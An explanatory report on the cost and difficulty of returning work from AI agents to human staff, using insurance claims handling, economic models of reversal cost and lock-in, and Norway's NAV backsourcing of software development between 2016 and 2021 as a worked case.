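# How hard it is for organisations to take back functions handed to AI agents

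## What taking a function back involves

Companies and public bodies have paid outside suppliers to run parts of their operations since the 1970s, and some later took the work back. They now hand the same kinds of work, such as customer service, software maintenance and document analysis, to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step work with limited supervision. They often assume they can take the work back if things go badly. How hard that is depends on what the organisation would have to rebuild, and the claims department of an insurance company is a good example.

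The people in a claims department decide whether the insurer must pay a claim, and how much. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* (2025), they investigate the loss, compare it with the policy, look for fraud, consult doctors and lawyers, negotiate a settlement and authorise the payment. They also have to know a lot about what their company insures; someone who handles flood claims, for example, needs to know local construction costs. Beginners work on small claims under an experienced colleague and get larger ones as they learn. Some US states also require a course or an exam before an adjuster can work, though in some states an insurer's own employees can work under the company's licence.

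Suppose the insurer hands this department to an outside claims firm. Some adjusters move to the supplier and others leave, the files go into the supplier's system, and the insurer keeps a few managers to watch the contract. To take the department back, the insurer has to end the contract, recover the files, set up its own claims system and find adjusters. Some of the supplier's staff know the insurer's policies, and the insurer may be able to hire them. It can also recruit more widely. The United States had roughly 356,000 claims adjusters, examiners and investigators in 2024, of whom 35% worked for property and casualty insurers and 28% for agencies, brokerages and similar businesses.

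Insurers have already handed parts of this work to AI agents. In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia, where seven agents process claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes how a planner agent starts the work and a cyber agent watches over data security. Other agents check the customer's cover, confirm that a storm took place, look for signs of fraud and work out the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary for a human employee, who makes the payment decision. Allianz has gone further in German pet insurance, where 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026). Vendors now also offer to take on much harder claims. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covers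 a product that its maker, CLARA Analytics, calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. That is a sales description and does not show that any insurer has given up its adjusters.

An insurer taking claims back from AI agents would have its files and, if it had kept the agents' logs, a record of how each claim went. But unlike the client of a claims firm, it would have no supplier's staff to hire, since no person had been doing the work. New adjusters would have to learn the insurer's policies with few or no colleagues who already knew them. Project Nemo also takes over small, simple claims, which are the ones beginners learn on. The insurer could still recruit from the outside labour market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that US jobs in these occupations will fall by 5% between 2024 and 2034, with about 21,600 openings a year.

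### Outsourcing, backsourcing and AI agents

Outsourcing means paying an outside supplier to run a function the organisation could run itself. Researchers have disagreed about how much work must be handed over before the term applies. In early research, Rudy Hirschheim and Mary Lacity reserved it for cases where outside suppliers received more than 80% of the information-systems budget, as von Bary and Westner (2018) note in *Information Systems Backsourcing*. Later studies apply it to much smaller pieces of work, down to hosting a single application.

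When the work is a business process such as claims, payroll or customer service, the usual term is business-process outsourcing. *Business process outsourcing studies* (Lacity, Solomon and colleagues, 2011) defines it as sourcing business processes through external service providers. Gartner's *Business Process Outsourcing (BPO)* adds that the provider "owns, administrates and manages" the process and that the client holds the provider to measurable performance targets. Under such a contract, the client sees the results but may see little of how the provider achieves them.

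Backsourcing means bringing an outsourced function back under the organisation's own ownership and staff. Molléri, Lassenius and Jørgensen (2021), in *Backsourcing of Software Development*, treat it as a process that starts with the decision to bring the work back and ends once the organisation has successfully reintegrated it. Measuring how long a reversal takes from the end of the contract therefore leaves out the months of planning and negotiation before it.

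*Reshoring and Insourcing* (Foerstl, Kirchoff and Bals, 2016) distinguishes backsourcing, which changes who does the work, from reshoring, which changes where it is done. When the toy brand Wham-O moved Frisbee production from a Chinese supplier to an American one, the location changed but an outside firm still did the work. When JP Morgan Chase took back information systems that IBM had been running for it in the United States, only the ownership changed. A company can also change both at once, as the headphone maker Sleek Audio did when it left a Chinese supplier for its own American plant. People often confuse the two terms. The Obama administration's "Insourcing American Jobs" forum, for example, was about reshoring. Only a change of ownership obliges an organisation to relearn how to do something, so evidence about reshoring is of little use in judging how hard it is to take a function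 back.

AI agents have no single accepted definition. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* describes them as partly autonomous systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them in pursuit of particular goals, using tools where necessary. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over longer periods. Project Nemo, with its seven agents, is closer to agentic AI, but the difference matters little when taking a function back, so "AI agent" can refer to both.

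How easily an organisation can take a function back depends more on how closely people supervise the agent than on how capable it is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy from capability, meaning how well an agent performs on benchmarks. Its scales of autonomy run from a tool under full human control to a system that works without any oversight, and it says that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. An insurer that had an adjuster work through every claim with a very capable agent would still have people who could carry on without it, whereas an insurer that let a weaker agent run alone might not.

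### Return to people, model switch and mixed arrangements

An organisation that says it has reversed an AI deployment may mean one of several things. In a return to people, staff take the work back from an AI system. In a model switch, the organisation changes its AI supplier or model and the work stays automated. In a mixed arrangement, people take back some of the work, perhaps the disputed or expensive claims, and agents keep the rest.

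Outsourcing has close parallels. Among the 26 cases that Molléri and colleagues collected, two companies considered bringing the work back in-house but changed suppliers instead, and two others ended with part of the work in-house and part outside. Changing suppliers ends a relationship the company disliked, but does not restore its ability to do the work itself.

The same is true of switching models. In January 2026 Allianz (2026) announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic that includes automating operations with agentic AI. If an insurer in such a partnership switched to another company's model, its engineers would have to rewrite instructions, reconnect the agents to the claims system and test the new model on old claims. This could take a lot of work, but a modest technical team could do it, and the team would not need to be much larger if the insurer handled more claims.

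The work of returning claims handling to people grows with the number of claims. Twice as many claims need roughly twice as many adjusters, and each new adjuster needs a desk, a supervisor and time to learn. Allianz built Project Nemo in under 100 days, for one narrow type of claim with a limit of 500 Australian dollars. Training a single auto-damage appraiser on the job may take several months, even with an experienced appraiser to learn from, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

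When an organisation takes back only part of a function, the difficulty depends on which part. If an insurer has kept a few senior adjusters, giving them the difficult claims may take weeks. If it has kept none, the difficult claims are the worst to start with, because beginners cannot handle them. The insurer also needs a rule for which claims go to a person, and somebody has to notice when the rule misdirects a claim.

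### Unable or unwilling

Most organisations that hand over a function never take it back, but this alone doesn't show whether they could. Some are content because the new arrangement is cheaper or better, and they would choose it again today. Others look the same from outside but would prefer to have the work in-house, and stay only because leaving costs too much. This is known as lock-in.

The difference between being unwilling to take a function back and being locked in depends on the reversal cost, which is the one-off cost of the move. It covers exit fees, hiring, training, lost output and running two arrangements at once during the handover. An insurer whose agents do the work as well as adjusters would, for 2 million dollars a year less, is unwilling to go back and would be even if the move were free. Another insurer would gain 1 million dollars a year from having its adjusters back,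 through fewer wrong payments, but faces a reversal cost of 5 million. If it plans three years ahead, it is locked in, because it would gain only 3 million in that time. A deadline can create a stricter kind of inability. If the agents stop working on Monday, an insurer with no adjusters cannot process Monday's claims at any price.

The outsourcing literature includes cases where organisations were unable to take work back. In the cases Molléri and colleagues studied, the reasons against backsourcing (bringing outsourced work back in-house) were missing in-house skills, high switching costs and dependence on the supplier. One telecom company had taught its supplier how to make its products. By the time the company wanted the work back, the supplier had become a competitor and was the only one with the expertise. A participant in the study said the company had to pay "a huge amount" to recover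 part of the work. Von Bary and Westner cite modelling work in which an organisation can lose so much internal knowledge that backsourcing no longer makes economic sense.

Organisations sometimes also hesitate for reasons unrelated to the merits. Taking work back can look like admitting a mistake, and von Bary and Westner report an argument that some companies will do it only once a crisis threatens their existence. The reasons managers give may not be the real ones. In one case reviewed by Molléri and colleagues, the company gave cost savings as its official reason for backsourcing, but the researchers wondered whether the real reason was the chief executive's low opinion of the contract.

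### Knowledge, retained staff and parallel running

Part of what an organisation needs in order to do a job is codified knowledge, which somebody has written down in documents, code, data or logs. In a claims department this includes the policy wordings, the payment tables and the files of past claims. Tacit knowledge is the part that people hold in their experience and have not written down, such as a sense of which repair estimates are too high, or when a claimant's story deserves a second phone call. (Molléri and colleagues call the two explicit and implicit.)

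Organisations recover codified and tacit knowledge in different ways. They can copy codified knowledge if the supplier kept good records and the contract gives access to them. Tacit knowledge moves with people, and the companies in the review recovered it by hiring the supplier's employees, having newcomers work beside experienced staff, or slowly learning on the job. AI agents can leave plenty of codified knowledge behind. For example, Project Nemo's audit agent writes up the decisions on every claim. It is less clear how much a new adjuster could learn from these summaries.

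Retained staff are important for taking a function back. These are employees whom the organisation keeps on and who still understand the function after the handover. Von Bary and Westner point to research that recommends keeping qualified people to check the quality of the supplier's work and to keep building the knowledge needed to take the function back later. The Allianz employees who approve food-spoilage payments could serve as retained staff, although a person who only reads summaries gets less practice than one who investigates claims.

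Parallel running means operating the old and the new arrangement side by side during a handover, so that mistakes in the new one do not stop the service. It is expensive, because the organisation pays for the same work twice. Some companies in the outsourcing cases did something close to it. One put off ending its contract until its own team was ready, and a disc manufacturer bought the same hardware as its supplier to build and test a copy in-house. Parallel running needs an old arrangement that still works, so an organisation whose supplier has already gone cannot use it.

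### The five parts of a reversal

There is no standard procedure for taking a function back. Only two of the 17 papers that Molléri and colleagues reviewed described it as a series of stages, and those two had little in common. The reviewers identified five parts of the process from the cases. These parts overlap in practice and do not always come in the same order.

1. Managing the change means deciding what to bring back and planning the work, and explaining the decision to staff and senior managers.
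2. Dealing with the supplier means ending the contract and agreeing on what the supplier will do during the handover. One company whose contract had no exit terms spent two months negotiating such an agreement.
3. Building competence means getting knowledge back from the supplier and training people in whatever is still missing. It went badly where trust had broken down or the contract did not oblige the supplier to help.
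4. Building the organisation means recruiting staff, persuading key people to stay, and setting up the systems they will work with.
5. Transferring ownership means that the new team takes responsibility for the function and keeps the service going. In one case the team kept daily operations running but had to suspend new software development until it had the skills.

The list is based on a small, mixed set of cases, only six of them about software development, and the reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies. It is still a useful checklist for taking functions back from AI agents. Dealing with the supplier and building competence would probably change the most, because a model provider has no adjusters to lend and no experienced team for new staff to work alongside.

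Each part takes time and money, and depends on knowledge that the organisation has kept or must recover. These three requirements measure how hard a reversal is. Norway's welfare agency, for example, took three years to bring back more than 100 systems and build a development organisation of over 300 people, and Lassenius, Mohagheghi and Seide Molléri (2025), in *Bringing it home*, found no clear evidence that the change saved significant costs. Spending more money can save some time, and several companies in the earlier cases paid for consultants or temporary specialists. It saves less time for an insurer with many new adjusters, because they still need to work through many small claims before taking on large ones.

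## What theory predicts about the cost of reversal

An insurer that has handed its claims department to AI agents will take it back only if the work then improves or costs less by enough to make up for the cost of reversal. Economists and management researchers have long studied why leaving a supplier costs so much, and in 2026 several of them published models of the same problem for AI.

### Investments that fit only one relationship

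Transaction cost economics compares doing work in-house with buying it from a supplier. Besides the price of the work, it includes the cost of negotiating the contract, monitoring the supplier and enforcing the terms. It predicts that the best choice depends on how uncertain the work is, how often the two sides deal with each other, and how specific their investments are, meaning how little they would be worth outside the relationship. Ten of the 31 publications on backsourcing that von Bary and Westner reviewed use this theory.

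Investments specific to one business relationship are the main reason leaving is expensive. An insurer can choose among many claims firms before it signs a contract. Afterwards, the supplier's staff learn the insurer's policies, and the insurer rewrites its procedures around the supplier's software. Moving to a rival would mean making these investments again, so the supplier can raise its price considerably before the insurer would gain by leaving. Suppliers therefore have a reason to create lock-in, especially in a competitive market, according to research that von Bary and Westner cite.

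The same review describes eight types of switching cost that Whitten and colleagues identified, and surveys of outsourcing clients have tested whether such costs keep clients from leaving. The types include setting up a new arrangement, transferring information, uncertainty about how well IT will run afterwards, and sunk investment, which is money the client has already spent. Sunk investment doesn't belong in the reversal cost, because the money is gone whether the client stays or leaves. But managers who dislike writing off an investment may count it anyway and stay longer than they should.

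The instructions and software connections written for one AI model are specific investments too, but they matter little for a return to people, since new adjusters don't need them. Such a return is costly because the insurer has discarded the years it invested in teaching its adjusters its own policies. Adjusters who leave can't use much of that knowledge at another insurer, and the first insurer has to pay to teach it to new ones.

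### Knowledge needed to regain knowledge

A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, which depends on what the firm already knows. An experienced adjuster who reads an AI agent's summary of a water-damage claim may notice that the agent never asked about earlier leaks, an omission that a beginner could miss.

Firms that have kept little knowledge are slow to rebuild it. Suppose each experienced adjuster can train two beginners a year and, generously, that beginners can train others after one year. An insurer that kept 12 experienced adjusters would have 36 after a year. An insurer that kept four would need two years to reach 36, and an insurer that kept none couldn't start until it had hired one.

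In their review, von Bary and Westner report that companies often focus on managing suppliers and neglect their own absorptive capacity, meaning their ability to learn from those suppliers. They also cite a finding by Goo and colleagues that outsourcing lasts longer where the supplier has acquired much of the IT knowledge. Lost absorptive capacity would explain this, but so would a supplier that had become very good at the job. Nagpal, also cited in the review, predicts that taking systems back will go better for companies that can integrate systems themselves and have modular IT.

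### When a reversal pays

A short formula captures the comparison between the reversal cost and the gains over the years a firm plans for. Let *A* be the yearly cost of the agents, *H* the yearly cost of doing the work in-house, *K* the reversal cost and *T* the number of years in the plan. Going back pays if

*T* × (*A* − *H*) > *K*, which is the same as *A* > *H* + *K* / *T*.

Suppose an insurer that uses AI agents to handle claims could do the work in-house for 100 a year, in any currency. The reversal cost is 90, and the insurer plans three years ahead without discounting future money. Spread over three years, the reversal cost is 30 a year, so the insurer keeps the agents until they cost more than 130 a year. If they cost less than 100, it has no reason to go back because they are cheaper than in-house handling. If they cost between 100 and 130, the insurer is locked in because in-house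 handling would be cheaper, but the savings over three years wouldn't cover the reversal cost.

The yearly cost of the agents has to include their failures, such as wrong payments, complaints and fines. If the insurer pays 95 for the agents and their failures cost another 40, the true total is 135 and going back is worthwhile. An insurer that notices only half of the failures will put the total at 115 and keep the agents. Agency theory, which is also common in research on backsourcing, deals with this problem, where a client cannot fully observe what its supplier does. Losing experienced staff makes the problem worse, because they are the people most likely to notice a bad decision.

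The range in which the insurer is locked in widens if the reversal cost grows with time. Former adjusters retire, take other jobs or lose their skills, at rates that researchers have measured for several kinds of work. The insurer may also launch policies that no employee has handled. If this adds 15 a year to the reversal cost, the figures change as follows.

| Years since the handover | Reversal cost | Yearly cost of the agents above which going back pays |
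|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 130 |
| 2 | 120 | 140 |
| 4 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | 180 | 160 |

The threshold rises by 5 a year, so a supplier that started below 130 and raised its price by 4 a year would never give the insurer a reason to leave. The reversal cost could also fall, for example if other insurers dismissed their adjusters and experienced people became easy to hire.

Short plans make lock-in worse too. If the agents cost 120, going back would save 60 over three years, which is less than the reversal cost of 90. An insurer that repeats this calculation every year will never go back, and after ten years it will have overpaid by 200. With a five-year plan, the threshold for going back is 118, so the insurer would have gone back at the start. Discounting raises the threshold because it makes later savings count for less. At 10% a year, the three-year threshold goes from 130 to about 136.

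### Paying for the right to leave

So far the insurer has known what its agents will cost, but in practice the price, the quality of the work and the rules can all change, which makes a right to leave valuable. Such a right is a real option, which is like a financial option but applies to a business decision. The holder may do something at a price fixed in advance, but doesn't have to. Benaroch and colleagues (2010) used option pricing to model outsourcing contracts. In their model, as von Bary and Westner summarise it, companies prefer contracts that let them leave for a lump-sum penalty, and are less likely to take work back without that flexibility.

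An example shows how to price the right to take the work back, and why uncertainty makes that right worth more. Suppose the insurer learns after one year what the agents will cost in each of the following three years. That annual cost is equally likely to be 90 or 110 in a calm market, and 60 or 140 in a volatile one. The average in both markets is 100, the same as the annual cost of doing the work in-house. The contract fixes the total cost of reversal at 60.

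In the calm market, going back would save the insurer at most 30, which is less than the reversal cost of 60, so the right to go back is worth nothing. In the volatile market, going back saves 120 if the agents turn out expensive, which leaves 60 after the reversal cost. This happens half the time, and otherwise the insurer keeps the agents and loses nothing, so the right is worth 30. If reversal cost 90 instead, the right would be worth 15. The insurer should therefore pay up to 15 for a clause that lowers the cost from 90 to 60.

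A firm may also put off leaving because future prices are uncertain. Suppose the agents cost 135 this year and will cost either 95 or 175 in each of the next two years, again with equal chances. Going back now has an expected gain of 15 over the three years. If the insurer waits a year and goes back only if the price rises, its expected gain is 30, so it stays for now even though the agents already cost more than 130. Waiting is less attractive if the reversal cost is growing. In this example, the advantage of waiting disappears if a year's delay raises that cost from 90 to 120.

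A contract with an AI provider can set only part of the reversal cost in advance. The provider could agree to waive its termination fee, hand over the logs and keep the service running while the insurer rebuilds. But it can't guarantee what the insurer will pay to hire and train adjusters, which may be most of the cost of returning the work to people.

### Never going back because AI keeps getting cheaper

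Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a firm that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lower cost after an adjustment for risk. AI replaces a person if

*C*(AI) + *λR*(AI) < *C*(human) + *λR*(human),

where *C* is the yearly cost, *R* is the risk and *λ* is how much the firm cares about risk. The risks of AI include errors, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation. The model assumes that the cost of a more capable AI system rises no faster than the pay of a more skilled person. It also assumes that the cost of training the system becomes negligible for each user as more people use it.

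In the worked example, a junior analyst at a professional services firm costs 94,000 dollars a year, plus 7,500 for risk. The AI system costs 10,950 dollars, plus 30,000 for risk. The AI system is about 60,000 dollars cheaper, even with a risk charge four times as large. The wage, price and risk figures are illustrative and were not measured in a real firm.

The model includes a result called the "irreversibility of automation". If AI costs never rise, then once AI has become cheaper than a person at some task, the firm never gives the task back. The result assumes that human costs and the firm's constraints stay fixed and that switching costs are negligible, so *K* in the reversal rule is zero and no firm can be locked in. The firm could return to people tomorrow for free and stays with AI only because AI is cheaper, so the result doesn't show how hard going back would be.

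Banerjee and Singh state these conditions and note that new regulation, higher AI risk or real switching costs could change the outcome. On their figures, a firm that could switch freely would return to its analyst once the AI system's risk (*R*), which starts at 20,000 dollars, passed about 60,000. If a return cost 90,000 dollars per position and the firm planned three years ahead, the risk would have to pass about 80,000. The assumption of fixed human costs is also doubtful, because a firm that has dismissed its analysts can't immediately hire equally experienced ones on the same terms.

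### Staying while quality falls

A firm might also stay with AI as the results get worse. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) examines this possibility for individual users, who either check an AI system's output or accept it with little scrutiny. Their choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two colleagues get 3 each if both check and 1 each if neither does. If only one checks, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

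For a larger population, Hila adapts a formula from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied how inferior technologies hold on to their users. The benefit of using AI when *n* people use it is

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *rn*,

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort of getting them and *r* is what each user gains when one more person works the same way. Arthur's version has benefits that keep growing with the number of users. In Hila's version, quality falls once adoption passes some level, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them.

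Suppose the effort is 1 and *r* is 0.05. With 100 users and a quality of 10, each user gets 15. With 200 users and a quality of 7, each gets 17, so everyone has more reason to stay even though quality has fallen by 30%. Somebody who left for a method with a quality of 10 that nobody else used would get only 10. The formula has no term for the cost of leaving, but Hila adds it in the surrounding argument. Hila's example is a person who would prefer cheaper and more private software but stays with the old suite because it is familiar, works with everything else and is what their collaborators use.

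Something similar could happen among firms, though Hila does not model them. If most insurers use AI agents to settle claims in minutes, one that goes back to adjusters may lose customers every year. This raises the yearly cost of in-house work, *H*, but does not change the one-off cost of reversal. If the lost business is worth 15 a year, the insurer in the earlier example keeps its agents until they cost 145. No insurer would want to go back first, even though all of them might prefer to go back together.

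Lock-in is one of three outcomes that Hila considers plausible. In the second, enough users keep checking to prevent lock-in, and in the third, institutions impose requirements such as audits and disclosure. The paper contains no data and does not estimate how likely each outcome is.

### Running out of people to promote

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) gives a reason why the cost of reversal would grow the longer AI has been doing the work. It models a firm in which juniors do tasks that rely on codified knowledge and seniors do tasks that need tacit knowledge. AI helps with both, and over time it takes over more of what only seniors could do. The central assumption is that juniors become seniors only by working without AI on tasks that AI cannot yet cover. Each year 5% of the seniors retire, and the firm can replace them only by promoting juniors.

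A "pipeline index" measures how fast the firm produces new seniors compared with 2022. It multiplies the number of juniors, the share of their work they do without AI, and the share of all tasks that AI doesn't cover. In the baseline simulation for 2035, the firm has 96% as many juniors as in 2022, they do 43% of their work without AI, and the share of tasks AI doesn't cover is 87% of what it was. The index is therefore 0.36, meaning the firm produces new seniors at about a third of the 2022 rate. Most of the fall comes from juniors handing their work to AI.

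The model also gives the time needed to turn an average junior into a senior through unassisted practice:

years = (1 / 0.2) × ln[(1 − *S*) / (1 − 0.9)].

Here *S* is the juniors' average skill, 0.9 is the skill a senior needs, and 0.2 is the assumed speed of learning. As *S* falls from 0.73 in 2022 to 0.39 in 2035, the time juniors need to reach 0.9 rises from 4.9 years to 9.0. If the reversal cost of 90 in the insurer example were all for training and grew in the same proportion, it would reach about 165, and the insurer would keep using its agents until they cost 155.

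Managers in this model have little reason to prevent the decline. A team that started with ten seniors and about 14 juniors saves 367,000 euros a year by 2035, while the work it can no longer do properly is worth at least 26,000. Catrinescu then simulates a shock in 2040, such as a new regulation, that makes a quarter of the firm's work depend on human judgement again. In the baseline, the firm still fails to deliver 16% of its work in 2052, compared with 9% in 2050 without the shock. Giving juniors a fifth of the uncovered work to do unaided raises the pipeline index to 0.59, but the lower quality is equivalent to losing about 4% of each year's output.

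These results depend on rates that nobody has measured, including how quickly AI suppliers turn tacit knowledge into something their models can use. Catrinescu acknowledges this, and notes that if this conversion rate is close to zero, the firm needs fewer juniors but keeps its seniors. The model also leaves out hiring seniors from other firms, which many companies would try first. Hiring would help a single firm a great deal, but much less if every firm in the industry had stopped training people.

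### Predictions that data could test

The three theoretical models of AI show what follows from their assumptions, and their numbers are mostly chosen to illustrate the argument, so they are not evidence that reversal is hard or easy. Banerjee and Singh call their analysis normative, meaning that it identifies the cheapest arrangement rather than describing how firms behave. Their seven testable predictions include sudden jumps in AI adoption and fewer layers of management, but none concerns returning work from AI to people.

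The reversal rule predicts that if reversal costs are negligible, firms should go back to staff as soon as agents become more expensive. If the costs are large, firms should keep the more expensive agents for some time, and for longer the more years they have been without staff. Testing this would require the yearly cost of agents, including their failures, at firms that went back to staff and firms that kept agents. Testing Hila's argument would require tracking the quality of work as more people in a field delegate it, and comparing workplaces that require checks with those that don't.

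Some of Catrinescu's predictions can be tested with data that already exist or soon will. Job advertisements should show entry-level work in exposed occupations becoming harder. Payroll records should show by 2028 that junior employment stops falling before senior employment drops. The most useful test for reversal would measure how well firms' juniors work without AI, then follow the firms through a change in regulation. Where juniors had come to rely completely on AI, firms should recover on tasks that are common across the industry, as their AI supplier catches up, but not on work specific to the firm. Catrinescu also expects firms that shrink through voluntary departures to lose their ability to train people faster than firms that choose who leaves, because the most experienced staff find other jobs most easily.

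## A documented reversal: Norway's welfare agency, 2016 to 2021

In theory, an organisation rebuilds a function faster if it has kept people who understand it, and it risks losing its most experienced people when they are free to leave. Both ideas can be compared with a real case at NAV, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, which took back most of its software development from suppliers between 2016 and 2021. NAV manages a third of the Norwegian state budget and pays more than 40 benefits, including pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefit. In 2022 it had more than 22,000 employees, 850 of them in the IT department.

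Between October 2019 and August 2021, Lassenius and colleagues interviewed 61 people about the change. They spoke to directors, team leaders, developers, union representatives and nine people from six suppliers. They also analysed internal documents, records of software releases since 2016, faults that users had reported since mid-2017, and data on staff and costs. One of the three researchers, Parastoo Mohagheghi, was a senior adviser at NAV. This gave the team unusually good access but may also have biased the study, although she had no part in the backsourcing. Several NAV employees read the paper and asked for no changes.

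### Why NAV outsourced and then changed course

A merger created NAV in 2006, and the new agency inherited about 300 IT systems and about 600 contracts for developing and maintaining them. Several of the large systems badly needed modernising. An IT project at the earlier welfare organisation had failed so badly that parliament held hearings about it. NAV's IT director decided to outsource the development and maintenance of most systems, assuming that the best expertise was on the open market and that NAV could not compete for it. The IT department made this decision alone, and NAV did not consider it strategic at the time.

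NAV continued to run the systems day to day. It also kept functional advisers, who knew the welfare benefits and helped the rest of the agency deal with suppliers, and technical advisers, who followed the technology. But its employees could not change any code, and over the years the suppliers came to know the software much better than NAV did.

The arrangement was expensive. NAV and its suppliers each had their own project managers, team leaders and testers for the same work. Suppliers fixed faults for a set price and charged extra for changes, so the two sides often argued about whether a problem was a fault or a change. One supplier's representative recalled that in 2015 the firm spent more time on planning and advice than on building software. Most new versions went out only four times a year.

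In 2014 the consultancy McKinsey criticised the high cost of development in a report for NAV's director. A new IT director later estimated that an employee cost 1 million kroner (about 100,000 dollars) less per year than a consultant. A working group in the IT department drew up a plan for taking systems back from suppliers, which top management saw in August 2016 and approved in January 2017. The case was strongest for systems that did something unique to NAV, were central to its work, were critical or complex, or used technology that NAV wanted to keep. NAV planned to leave systems near the end of their lives with suppliers, and to buy standard software where it could.

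### Moving the work system by system

Lassenius and colleagues sum up NAV's approach in six principles:

1. Create a clear strategy and explain it to everyone.
2. Let each unit decide how to carry it out.
3. Build teams that can do the whole job.
4. Give those teams central help with hiring, contracts and training.
5. Treat suppliers as partners.
6. Take over gradually.

NAV took back more than 100 systems, but that number is a poor guide to how much work the reversal involved. The systems belonged to ten areas, which had about 410 people from NAV and its suppliers when the takeover began. The area for public websites and online services had more than 70 systems but only 25 people, while pension and disability benefits had a single large system and 80 people.

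Each area made its own plan, which let NAV start quickly but left the first teams without much guidance. One department drew up a detailed model of the process, with decision points and dependencies, and then found it too complicated to follow. A simpler version covered contracts, skills, teams and readiness for change, but few areas adopted it.

NAV did not end any contract early. Its contracts typically ran for four years, with two optional one-year extensions, and most areas timed their takeover to finish by the end of the four years. Three areas needed an extension, and one of them used both years. A takeover lasted between six months and more than two years. NAV had completed most of them by the end of 2019 and the last in early 2021, about four and a half years after top management first saw the plan.

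During a takeover, NAV put its own developers into the supplier's team instead of setting up a rival one. New employees worked beside the supplier's programmers, often in pairs on the same code, and went through the documentation and known faults with them. Once the new team knew enough, it formally took responsibility for one system, or one part of a large system, and moved on to the next. This was a form of parallel running, and NAV took over all the systems without interrupting its services.

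The old contracts obliged suppliers to help transfer a system to another supplier, for a fee, but did not provide for a transfer to NAV itself, so NAV negotiated the same help. It also dropped the financial penalties for serious faults, because suppliers did not want to be held responsible for mistakes that NAV's employees might make in the code.

Suppliers had good reasons to cooperate. They could charge for the hours they spent teaching, and NAV offered them a new kind of contract, hiring individual consultants instead of whole teams. Many consultants kept working on the same systems as members of NAV's teams. NAV therefore kept access to much of the tacit knowledge it needed, though it still paid consultants' rates for some of it.

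Areas needed less teaching when their staff already knew the systems well. Staff in four areas thought they understood their systems well enough and lacked only programming skills, and in two of those areas they thought they knew the systems better than the suppliers did. Four other areas needed a lot of technical help. The formal transfer of knowledge took two to six months, but some interviewees said that a new person needed up to two years to become fully productive. Lassenius and colleagues say the reasons some takeovers took longer included weak knowledge of the systems, the number and complexity of the systems, and trouble with recruitment. The role of weak knowledge fits the theory of absorptive capacity, although the researchers did not measure how much each cause contributed.

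### Finding the developers

NAV had a poor reputation among programmers, who associated it with rigid procedures and failed projects. The IT director made changing this a personal mission. NAV advertised, appeared at conferences, took on student interns and paid IT staff more than its other employees. It told applicants that they would work with modern methods and do something useful for society. General advertisements for senior developers soon stopped working, and NAV did better when it advertised places in particular teams, such as the team for a specific benefit. It also hired some well-known senior developers from private companies, and they attracted others.

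NAV employed 90 developers in 2017 and 309 in 2021. It had almost none in 2015, according to PwC's *Evaluering av Prosjekt 3 i NAV* (2023), an outside evaluation of a later NAV software project. NAV did not try to poach its suppliers' staff, a step that might have soured relations with the suppliers, but some of those staff applied for the open jobs anyway, including people who knew NAV's old mainframe systems.

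Recruitment problems delayed several takeovers. One team leader said knowledge transfer was impossible while "there was no one to transfer to", so the team had to keep hiring consultants. Many of the new employees were junior, and the systems and benefit rules were hard to learn. Suppliers had also changed their staff from time to time, but they had an efficient way of introducing new people, which NAV had yet to develop.

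### Knowledge lost while bringing the work back

NAV's new teams combined developers with product owners, who came from the departments responsible for the benefits and decided what to build. The teams no longer needed advisers to pass messages between those departments and a supplier. Some functional advisers became product owners or coaches, and some technical advisers became developers or data specialists. Others went for months without a clear role, and nobody told them what would happen next. One team leader described half a year of frustration, during which reassigning people only passed the problem to other teams.

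Many of these advisers left, taking their knowledge of the benefits and systems with them. An agile coach, who helped teams adopt new working methods, expected the loss to slow development for years while others learned the same things. NAV had retained these advisers throughout the outsourcing, then lost them while taking the work back. Overall staff turnover stayed between 2% and 5% a year, so it gave little warning of the loss. Lassenius and colleagues do not report how many advisers left or what their departure cost.

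NAV was also in a hurry to stop paying some of the consultants who knew its systems best. A team leader told the researchers that the team could have been superb if it had been allowed to keep the consultants it wanted. The leader thought managers counted the saving from ending a contract but overlooked how long new staff would take to replace that knowledge.

Losing experienced people can affect later work, as it did in the project that PwC evaluated. In 2019 NAV began building new systems for sick pay and several related benefits, due at the end of 2020. It had just built a parental-benefit system, partly to reuse it for sick pay, and only one in eight developers on that project had been a NAV employee. The sick-pay team chose to start afresh with new technology, and the way NAV made this choice led people with experience of the parental-benefit system to leave the team. When the budget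 of 872 million kroner ran out in December 2022, two years after the deadline, the sick-pay system was still unfinished.

Another team took over the benefits for people caring for sick relatives in the summer of 2019. It insisted on reusing the parental-benefit system, recruited people who had worked on such projects, and delivered nearly everything by the summer of 2022. Sick pay was a larger task, so experience alone does not explain the difference in results. PwC also blames unclear management and conflicts that NAV failed to deal with, and says it does not criticise the decision to bring development in-house. But it describes a mood in which staff expected "double speed at half the price" and treated critical questions as disloyalty, which made problems hard to raise. NAV also began its planned cuts in case-handling staff before the sick-pay system was ready, which harmed both its employees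 and the people claiming benefits.

### What changed

In 2016 suppliers developed and maintained 91% of the software components in NAV's plan. By the end of 2021 NAV did this itself for about the same share of the components it still used. It took back more than it had planned because it managed to hire mainframe developers, which had seemed impossible in 2016, and because standard software bought as an online service met fewer of its needs than it had hoped. Taking over a system also mostly meant changing a contract, whereas replacing it would have required a large project.

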